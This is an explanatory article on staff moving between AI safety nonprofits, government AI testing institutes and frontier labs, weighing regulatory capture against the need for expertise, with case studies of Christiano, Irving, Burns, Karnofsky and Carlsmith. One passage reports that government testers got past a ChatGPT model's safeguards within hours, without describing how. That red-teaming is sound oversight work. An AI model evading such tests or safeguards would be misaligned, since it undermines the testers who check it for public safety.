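# The revolving door between AI safety nonprofits, government AI institutes and frontier labs

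## The organisations, the career routes and the two main arguments

A revolving door is the movement of staff between the organisations that oversee, fund or criticise an industry and the companies in it. People have long complained about revolving doors in banking and defence. AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, has one too. Its staff move between nonprofits and their funders, government institutes that test AI models, and frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general models. Critics fear that this movement leads to regulatory capture, in which a public overseer serves the industry more than the public. Defenders reply that few people know how to test these systems, and that those who do should work wherever they are most useful.

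### Nonprofits, funders and labs

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, after leaving OpenAI. ARC does mostly theoretical work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend. It also built a team that tested models for dangerous abilities, and in late 2023 that team split off as a separate nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR sets AI agents practical tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long a task they can complete. It has no authority over the labs, so it can test a model before release only if the company gives it access.

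Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, funds much of this nonprofit work. Reich (2025), a Stanford political philosopher, says in the talk *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that it began inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Reich was on GiveWell's board at the time and later advised the US institute. A funder cannot order a lab to do anything, but it influences which testers and critics can pay their staff.

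The labs have their own safety teams, which test the labs' models, publish alignment research and hire from the same pool as the nonprofits and government institutes. No nonprofit can match the labs' pay, much of which is in equity (shares or share options in the company), or offer daily work on models that nobody outside the lab has seen.

### The government institutes

In 2023 the Biden administration got the leading AI companies to agree to government tests of their newest models before release. The tests would mainly cover cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and whether a model could copy itself without human help. Governments then needed people to design and run the tests. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute around the Bletchley Park summit that November, and Vice President Kamala Harris used the same summit to announce an American one.

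The British institute (UK AISI) was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which Reich saw as a branding change. It is a research body inside the government, not a regulator, and it gives grants as well as testing AI systems. By its own account, it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million for grants.

The American institute (US AISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Congress never authorised or funded it, so it started on what Reich called "couch change" from the department's budget, and with some borrowed staff. Reich was one of them. Stanford, where he was a professor, lent him to the government at no cost under a law that lets outside bodies, often universities or foundations, pay for full-time federal employees. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center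 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, around the time of the executive order on "super intelligence" reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The US centre remains small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has had no permanent head since July 2026, when Chris Fall resigned after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* reported. His predecessor, Collin Burns, had lasted less than a week, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026).

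### What their access rests on

Neither institute can make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Britain would need new legislation for this, and MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the missing power among ten gaps in the country's framework in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). This mattered in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them, and Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The administration reversed itself in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

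The US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated the terms to suit the Trump administration, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. An executive order of June 2026 kept participation voluntary but brought in the National Security Agency, which is more powerful than the institute. The agency's director helps set a classified threshold for cyber ability and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to those models before the first outside partners get them.

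Some of what happens around these agreements is hard to call voluntary. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new Anthropic and OpenAI models. In October the administration's AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents. This pressure comes from the White House, while CAISSI itself still works through "voluntary agreements", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

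Testers who depend on a company's permission may go easy on it whatever their career plans. CAISI's official tasks also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so some friendliness to industry is part of the job. A lenient report on a lab is therefore poor evidence, on its own, about its author's motives.

### The main moves

| Person | From | To | Date |
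|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | Entrepreneur First, a start-up investor | British government, as an adviser on AI | 2023 |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | UK AISI | 2023 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | UK AISI | about the start of 2024 |
| Paul Christiano | ARC | US AISI | April 2024 |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | Anthropic | May 2024 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy, then the Carnegie Endowment | Anthropic | January 2025 |
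| Elizabeth Kelly | US AISI | Anthropic | 2025 |
| Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy | Anthropic | November 2025 |
| Collin Burns | Anthropic | CAISI | April 2026 |

Five of the nine moves involve Anthropic, and in four of those it is the destination. But these are prominent cases, which leave out people who stayed in their jobs and people who moved without attracting notice, so they cannot show how common any route is.

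### Why people move so much

The field is small. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* added up the staff of known organisations, including the labs' safety teams, and estimated that about 600 people worked full-time in technical AI safety and 500 in governance and other nontechnical work. The total depends on what counts as AI safety work, and the estimate is more than a year old.

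The field also has few employers. Someone who leaves UK AISI and wants to keep studying unreleased models can apply to only a few places, and the companies the institute tests are among the main options. Those companies also pay more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with attracting top technical talent despite its lower salaries. Better pay and access to models can explain a steady flow of staff from government to labs without a conspiracy.

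Some of these organisations also share a funder, Open Philanthropy. During the talk at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, Reich asked whether the hosts had Open Philanthropy funding. Told that they did, Reich remarked, "It's a good bet whenever one shows up." Open Philanthropy also helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown think tank where Ben Buchanan worked before becoming a White House adviser and one of the chief architects of Biden's executive order on AI. Open Philanthropy's own staff move too. Carlsmith was a senior adviser there before going to Anthropic, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*.

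Many people in this field also know each other through effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and working hours. Many of them concluded years ago that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and they encouraged one another to take jobs wherever they might reduce the danger, whether in a lab, a ministry or a charity. People who are now on opposite sides of a testing agreement may have known each other since university. Not everyone in the table came through the movement. Kelly, for example, joined US AISI from the White House.

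### The capture argument

"Capture" covers at least four mechanisms, and each would leave different traces.

The most familiar concern is that a tester who hopes to work at a lab has a reason not to annoy it, even without a job offer. If that hope influences testers' work, their findings about a lab should become milder or arrive later as their departure approaches, and labs should hire lenient testers over harsh ones. The idea would be weakened if labs were just as keen to hire testers who had embarrassed them. That is quite possible, because finding a serious flaw also shows skill. An official's later move to a lab is weak evidence of influence, because the job market is so small that many people who leave would go to a lab anyway.

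Checking any of this requires published findings, and fewer are now available in the US. According to ABC News, Congress began asking in August 2026 why the centre had stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a CAISI draft about measuring how much AI systems help people carry out harmful tasks, but guidance on methods can't show whether a tester was hard or soft on a particular company.

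A financial stake can influence even an official without ambition, because anyone who owns shares in a lab gains when it does well. This is a conflict of interest, a private stake or loyalty that could sway someone's professional judgement, whether or not it does. The usual remedies are divestment (selling or giving up the stake) and recusal (staying out of decisions that affect it). This is the easiest of the four mechanisms to check because it leaves paperwork. The critics' case would be stronger if an official kept shares while taking part in decisions about the company, and weaker if the official sold them before starting work or made a recusal that colleagues observed. However, shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and an official's clean declaration does not always rule out a conflict, because the stake may belong to a spouse.

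Loyalty and shared outlook are much harder to identify. Cultural capture is capture through shared outlook, friendship and status, without any payment or promise. An overseer who trusts old colleagues may accept their account of a risk without testing it. Agreement between an institute and a lab is weak evidence of capture, because people who already shared beliefs about AI chose to work at one or the other. It would be better evidence if an overseer treated a lab full of friends more gently than a rival that behaved the same way. An adverse finding against the overseer's former employer would be evidence against capture. Shared alarm about AI can also make an overseer stricter than the public would want.

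Finally, people carry confidential knowledge to a new employer. A former government tester knows how the tests work and may know the weaknesses of several competing models. Someone who leaves one lab for another knows the first lab's research plans. Even without copying a file, such a person could help a company prepare for tests or avoid a competitor's mistakes. If a developer hired a tester and its model then did unusually well on the institute's existing tests, but no better than before on new ones, that would suggest a leak. Equal results on old and new tests would be evidence against one. The absence of known leaks is limited evidence that none have happened, since successful leaks stay secret.

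### The expertise argument

The case for movement starts with technical skill. When Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Christiano and others to the US institute, she said it needed "the top talent our nation has to offer" (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). If experience at a lab or a specialist nonprofit matters, recruits who have it should find flaws that the developer and less experienced testers missed. If institutes staffed from universities or ordinary security firms did as well, the argument would be much weaker. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that UK AISI's pre-release tests found dozens of vulnerabilities, and that several other national institutes use its testing software, Inspect. This is evidence that the institute as a whole is skilled, but it does not show how much was due to former lab staff rather than to money,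 computing power and early access.

Trust might also ease access and cooperation, since a lab may show more to people it knows and explain its methods more frankly to someone who can follow them. If so, access should deepen after a trusted person arrives and shrink after that person leaves. By Reich's account, though, companies accepted testing out of self-interest, because they could say that they were not grading their own homework and they gained some protection if something went wrong. On this view, the negotiation was never difficult and personal ties were a convenience. The 2026 interruption fits this view better, because UK AISI's access stopped at the White House's request even though the institute lists former leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind teams among its senior staff. Personal ties may well affect how much a company tells its testers, but they did not prevent that interruption.

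The last claim is that safety researchers who join a lab can change decisions that outsiders only hear about afterwards. The best evidence would be a decision that went against the company's commercial interests, such as delaying a release, and that several people could trace to the new researcher. Broken safety commitments, or researchers who resign because nobody listened, would count against the claim, as would a case in which outside pressure had already forced the change. Labs have strong reasons to credit their own staff with influence, and the staff have reasons to believe they have it, so their testimony needs support from documents or from people who have since left. UK AISI says that its work with companies lets it support their safety decisions while its staff remain on the public payroll. Someone who defends a move into a lab therefore has to explain what the job there could achieve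 that this arrangement could not.

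## Researchers from labs and nonprofits in government institutes

### Pay, loans and fellowships

UK AISI set out early to hire people who had worked on frontier models. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, wrote in *AI Safety Institute* (2024) that its core performance measure was its staff's combined years of frontier AI experience, which had grown from 150 to 168 in about two months. Much of that experience can be gained only at the labs, so the institute had an incentive to hire from the companies it would be testing.

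The British institute could not match AI companies' pay. Salaries below the senior leadership go up to £145,000 (about $195,000), according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and many of the staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some call the job a "tour of duty".

American agencies can also borrow people under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, with or without reimbursing the employer. Stanford lent Reich at its own expense. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan while he worked in the Biden White House, and the government reimbursed the university each month, according to documents described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Both men were on leave from professorships, so they could work in government briefly without giving up their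 jobs.

Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that people on such loans were shaping policy for their organisations' funders. He named Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor who, with his wife, Cari Tuna, provides most of Open Philanthropy's money. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Examiner's main evidence of influence is that Buchanan worked on limiting chip exports to China and that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the limits. But Anthropic sent that letter in 2025, when the policy already existed, and a company's support for a rule doesn't show that it helped shape it.

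Nonprofits can also use the act to pay for government staff. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology fellows in congressional offices, federal departments and think tanks. Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found that Open Philanthropy had in effect created Horizon in 2022 and had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. Three senators who led on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI development, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

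Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has policy interests. Open Philanthropy had such interests and was also linked to the labs. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. A document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 only partly supports this reply. It said the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, and that it did not expect any particular worldview. Zwetsloot did not answer when asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

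The critics feared that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller rivals, but the two labs disagreed about it. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to require licences, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them because they looked "like picking winners". A fellow who favoured licences was therefore not simply acting for the labs. The complaint about disclosure is stronger. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board that oversees congressional ethics investigations, wanted fellows' backing fully disclosed, which would let lawmakers judge the advice. Zwetsloot blamed the arrangement on the government's shortage of permanent experts and hoped that such fellowships would one day be unnecessary.

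### Paul Christiano and the reported revolt at NIST

Christiano's move to US AISI in April 2024 caused an early public dispute over who should work at such an institute. Before founding ARC, he ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, where he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. According to NIST, his new job was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that could threaten national security. He had also been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and chooses some of its directors, but he gave up that role when he joined the government. NIST's announcement described his work at OpenAI and ARC and his part in starting METR's work, but did not mention the trust.

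In March, the technology news site VentureBeat had reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over the expected appointment. They reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism and to longtermism, which gives great weight to humanity's long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that the agency had rushed him through the hiring process.

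The report relied on at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation". It did not say how many people were threatening to resign, name any of them, or say whether any of the sources worked at NIST. Some readers concluded that none did, since a reporter would normally mention it, though an employee afraid of exposure might have asked for vague wording. The story would be literally true if only two scientists were unhappy. Some discontent at NIST seems likely, but there is little evidence of a revolt.

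The employees in that story objected mostly to Christiano's views. NIST's reputation rests on careful measurement, and they worried about a leader whose main concern was a catastrophe that nobody had yet observed. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists thought Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers that Biden's executive order had assigned to the institute. But he understood the apprehension, because testing for hypothetical risks was new to the agency. Since the institute had already been assigned those subjects, Christiano's beliefs were more likely to affect how it tested for them than whether it did.

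His ties raised a separate problem, because he would be testing models from OpenAI, where he had worked, and from Anthropic, which he had helped to oversee. Leaving the trust ended his formal duty to Anthropic, and recusal could have kept him out of particular decisions. Neither would change his opinions about how dangerous AI is, and any expert fit for the job will have such opinions. The better protection is to use tests that someone who disagrees with the tester can repeat with the same result.

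### Irving, Leung and Hogarth in Britain

Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind before starting at UK AISI in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself and that market pressure pushed companies to put speed before caution. He thought governments could help companies coordinate on safer choices, but only if someone gave officials sound technical evidence. He believed senior researchers willing to do that were even scarcer than safety researchers in general, so he expected to make more difference at AISI than in a lab. He also admitted to some relief at leaving, because safety work inside a lab can speed up AI progress too, which had made him uneasy.

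This argument is more useful than a general appeal to talent because it explains why the same person might do more for the public in government than in a company. In *Reflections on AISI*, written in 2026 as he prepared to leave, Irving gives an example from his first days, when he checked the technical wording of the safety commitments for the Seoul AI summit. He was moving back to California for family reasons, and planned to start a nonprofit for alignment research and continue advising the institute.

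Irving still believed in government work, but he had changed his mind about research. When he left DeepMind, he assumed that most of the safety research he would want to do fitted better inside a lab, with its access to the newest models. He later wrote, "This was a bad take!" and blamed it partly on "AI lab blinders". He now thought that groupthink, among other causes, kept the companies' safety teams within a narrow range of strategies. By his own account, then, a senior government researcher had brought a lab's assumptions into the job, which is close to what critics mean by cultural capture. His case also suggests that time outside a lab can weaken those assumptions. Both essays are also recruitment notices for UK AISI, which makes their praise of it somewhat less reliable.

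Jade Leung left OpenAI in 2023 for the institute, which tests OpenAI's models, and became its chief technology officer. By May 2026 she was also advising Keir Starmer, then prime minister, on AI. The institute's results are some evidence that it does not favour OpenAI. Its testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, The New York Times reported, and they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. But the institute keeps much of its research private, so outsiders cannot compare how rigorously it tested each company's models.

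Hogarth's conflict of interest was financial and therefore easier to deal with. When he became chair in June 2023, he held shares in four companies directly relevant to the new body's work: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. He gave up his holdings in all but Stability AI, and arranged to receive no personal gain from that one, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025). He sold the shares at a price based on their value in June 2023, so he could not profit from anything that happened after his appointment. Giving up the Anthropic shares cost him a lot, because the company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion.

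He remained a general partner at the investment firm Plural. He agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies directly within the institute's scope, with an exception for funds in which he was only a minor, passive investor. He also promised not to share confidential information with outside interests. The public has to trust him to keep that promise, whereas the sale left a record that others can check.

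### Collin Burns's few days at CAISI

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Burns had reportedly given up Anthropic equity to take the job, but was out within days.

Accounts conflict on whether Burns was pushed out. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that he was still going through onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days as director over his ties to Anthropic. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, also put his tenure at four days in a letter published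 by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). On the motive, Khanna wrote only that "many believe" hostility to Anthropic was behind it.

Anthropic faced plenty of hostility in Washington. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company because it would not loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering, by which he meant frightening lawmakers into passing rules that would hurt smaller competitors. In July 2026, by then an outside adviser, he called OpenAI and Anthropic a "duopoly" that was trying to eliminate open-source competition. Anyone who shared this view would have seen a former Anthropic researcher in charge of federal testing as part of the same plan.

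Burns did have a real conflict of interest, even without shares, because he would have been judging the work of recent colleagues. Recusal would have been awkward, since Anthropic is one of the main companies that CAISI tests and staying out of every decision about it would have kept him from much of the job. But the department knew where he had worked when it chose him, so the conflict is a weak explanation for his departure four days later, and the department's public explanation did not mention it. If ethics had been the worry, officials could have asked for a recusal plan or refused to consider anyone who had recently left a lab. The timing fits a political veto better, but the department has not confirmed this, so it remains an inference.

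Fall, who was appointed instead, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, while Khanna's letter cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out too. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

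Rejecting a director with ties to a lab did not make the centre independent, because the White House was gaining more control over it. Around the time of Burns's exit, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the director of science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information.

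### Whether shared staff secures access

UK AISI's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 are a partial test of whether personal ties help an institute gain access to models, because its access changed sharply within five months. In April the institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test Anthropic's Mythos model, and it released its findings six days after the company announced the model. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, although comparable American organisations had access. Ross Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. The institute did reportedly test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

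OpenAI and Anthropic were in very different positions, so OpenAI's greater openness may not have been due to Leung and Irving having worked there. In June the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models. The administration had first threatened such controls after learning that an organisation abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos, according to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). This gave Anthropic good reason to keep its next model in the US, whoever worked at the British institute. Mythos 5.1 also had relaxed safeguards and was open only to approved partners.

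The White House then asked both companies to hold new models back from British testers. Stan reported that the request came from Cairncross's office and that an official described it as existing policy for every new frontier model. If so, the Astra test is hard to explain, unless American officials had already finished with that model or OpenAI had read the policy differently.

Two models from two companies are too few to establish how much personal ties matter, but they do show that having a lab's early investor as chair does not guarantee access. The records of what each lab told testers are not public, so we can't tell whether such ties bring fuller answers once testers have a model.

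Britain regained its access through ministers. According to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026), Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, reportedly lobbied for the American reversal in October and said that Britain had worked closely with the US to keep its access. Narayan was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but would not promise that the arrangement would last. He said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

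## Safety staff who join frontier labs from funders and rival labs

### Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and joined Anthropic later that month. He had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team's job was to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people before anyone built one, and OpenAI had publicly pledged 20% of its computing power to the team. After resigning, Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute", Lawfare reported. He also complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

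Sutskever resigned too, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately. The company said it had chosen to spread the work across its research, according to Silicon Republic's *Former OpenAI safety lead joins rival firm Anthropic* (2024). Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Leader Leike to Join Rival Anthropic* (2024) reports that OpenAI formed a new safety team on the day Leike announced his new job. In his complaint, Leike didn't say how much of the promised computing power his team received, but people rarely leave a job like that over a small shortfall.

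At Anthropic, he set out to continue the same work. Fortune (2024) quoted his plans for a team that would study how people can supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge unaided, whether a strong model can learn good behaviour from a weaker supervisor, and how to use AI to do alignment research.

When safety staff join a frontier lab from a funder or a rival lab, no public overseer loses anyone, so the usual worry about capture hardly applies. Such moves can even do some good by rewarding the lab that researchers think is safer. One leading researcher left OpenAI for its closest rival after OpenAI, by his account, starved his team of resources. If labs compete for staff in this way, a lab that breaks a promise to its safety team risks losing researchers to a rival. But researchers outside a lab can judge it mainly by its reputation, which may outlast the conduct that earned it. These moves also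 deprive the lab that staff leave of internal critics, and the critics who know most about AI development end up working for the company they might otherwise have criticised.

### Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and two ways to handle a conflict

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2017 as part of the deal for the funder's $30 million grant. He left in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest, because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic, where she is now president. Through her he had a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

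In 2024 Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. He wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he no longer did much grantmaking, but that people were still unsure about his role in it. He considered this a serious problem because funders have power over the people they fund and because he was married to the president of an AI company. But he stayed on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for the time being.

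A commenter replied that the conflict was more alarming in someone who hoped to influence national policy. The commenter guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money from a pause in AI development, and said he ought to do something about it, such as selling the shares. Karnofsky answered that his wife did not plan to sell her whole stake, that this was her decision, and that the shares carried voting rights that affected who controlled Anthropic. He argued that selling would make little difference anyway, because he could not claim to be impartial about a company his wife ran. He also said that he would have no authority over grants and that readers could judge his arguments on their merits. He added that he had publicly said the world would pause AI development if it were up to him.

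The point about marriage is only partly convincing. Selling the shares would not have changed his loyalty to his wife, but it would have removed a large financial reason to favour the company. His other point, that readers could judge for themselves, was reasonable for a scholar who only wrote and gave advice, but it became much weaker when he took a job helping to write the company's rules.

Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company did not announce the appointment. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported it after he updated his LinkedIn profile. He worked under Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, on the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles the risks of its most powerful models. By his own account, he had begun advising Anthropic on that policy about a year after the company adopted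 it in 2023, so he was still at Carnegie at the time.

Luke Muehlhauser handled a similar conflict by leaving Anthropic's board. He worked at Open Philanthropy and held the board seat until 2024, when, in Anthropic's words, he stepped down "to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy". He explained that the seat conflicted with the funder's policy advocacy. Some people in the AI safety community thought he should have left Open Philanthropy instead, since it could easily have replaced him with someone of similar views. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was due to take control of his seat that July anyway, so the lost influence may have been small. After he stepped down, Open Philanthropy could criticise Anthropic more credibly, but it no longer had anyone on the board.

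### Joe Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its model, Claude, should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he discussed the main objections to the move in unusual detail.

The most basic objection is that Anthropic does more harm than good, because another strong competitor speeds up the race to build dangerous systems. Carlsmith thought the company was probably good for the world on balance, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. A frontier lab can study the newest models, share evidence of danger and show regulators that a precaution is practical, and he expected Anthropic to do more of this than its rivals. He also thought that someone could do good inside a harmful organisation, so he treated whether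 to work there as a separate question. In a footnote he admitted he was wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing at crippling commercial cost. This is a large concession, because a safety-minded company would matter most in those cases.

Carlsmith conceded more on the concentration of talent. Anthropic already employs a large share of the field, which could encourage groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company and leave too much depending on one organisation. He saw some benefit in having many like-minded colleagues, but mostly accepted that he was making the problem worse. One rough measure of the concentration is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which lab employees called for ways to slow automated AI development. By 28 July 2026, 533 of its 1,134 signatories worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI and 191 at Google. They were not all safety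 researchers, and Anthropic's staff knew that their chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed too.

Before starting, he negotiated what he would be free to publish. Anthropic must approve anything he publishes about his own work there. He may write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications team informally updated on what he plans to write about AI. If he could no longer write what he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. These terms are generous for a company employee, but they give Anthropic a veto over what he publishes on his own work, where he will have the most inside knowledge.

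Carlsmith also accepted that working at a lab could distort his views. He planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with the company, but would not rule out his opinions moving closer to his colleagues', since he might learn something. His best protection is that he had already published his main views on AI risk, so readers can see what changes. This is a better safeguard than self-examination. Irving, for example, noticed his own "AI lab blinders" only after leaving Google DeepMind.

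The last objection was that joining Anthropic would look like an endorsement. He agreed that it partly was one, because he felt more comfortable there than he would have at some of its competitors. But he also disagreed with what the companies were doing. He put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits, thought that no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and wrote that a wiser world would not let any of them build it yet. The essay makes his position clear, but many more people will hear that he joined than will read his reasons.

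### Equity, and what a charity pledge changes

Carlsmith had said he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave Anthropic or see its shares fall. Adam Scholl, commenting on the essay, thought this was not enough and that anyone who evaluates an AI model's character should first make sure they won't lose a fortune by concluding that it is unsafe.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing shares would largely remove it. But he did not want to turn down that much money casually. He could give much of it away, and he also wanted security, freedom to fund his own projects and the means to help his family. He planned to accept the shares for now and reconsider as he learned more about the job. He was also unsure what rule would be best for everyone. Paying safety staff the same amount in cash would remove the conflict, but expecting them to refuse shares without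 compensation would make safety jobs less attractive than the company's other jobs.

Another Anthropic employee said he could not remember thinking about his shares when he argued internally for something commercially costly. He believed that friends, status and a good job influenced him far more. A critic answered that people are often unaware of what influences them. Introspection is indeed poor evidence, but if the employee is right, refusing equity would leave most of the bias in place.

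Many people at Anthropic plan to give their shares away. Fortune (2026) reported that all seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth and that the company has said it will match employees' donations of shares. To see how far such a pledge helps, suppose an employee owns shares worth $10 million and has pledged 80% of them to charity. Anthropic then pauses training because of a safety concern, and its shares lose half their value.

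| Arrangement | Employee's loss | Charities' loss |
|---|---|---|
| No pledge | $5 million | $0 |
| 80% pledged | $1 million | $4 million |
| 80% pledged, and the company adds $2.5 million in shares | $1 million | $5.25 million |

The pledge cuts the employee's personal loss by four fifths, so self-interest becomes a much weaker reason to oppose the pause. But the shares still lose $5 million in total, so an employee who cares about malaria or AI safety as much as their own wealth has as strong a reason as before to keep the price high, and may feel better about acting on it. In the table's last row, the company matches a quarter of the original stake, which one member of staff says is the limit for later employees, and this match makes a pause cost charities even more.

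Pledges to donate shares also depend on the employee keeping them. In 2023 Karnofsky said his wife's pledge to donate 80% of her Anthropic shares was not legally binding. Selling the shares before the decision and giving away the cash would protect both the employee and the charities from a fall in price. Anthropic's staff have had chances to sell, including a sale of up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* However, some employees reportedly used earlier sales to buy more shares, hoping to have more to give later.

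Much of this money could go to nonprofits linked to effective altruism, as Transformer noted, and that would extend the conflict of interest beyond Anthropic. A safety nonprofit that expects large gifts from Anthropic's staff has a reason to hope the share price holds up, and perhaps to soften its criticism of the company.

### The dropped commitment to pause

Karnofsky went to Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is the clearest test of whether safety staff change a lab. The policy tied each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards. If a model reached a level before its safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to delay training or release. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to delay even if competitors did not.

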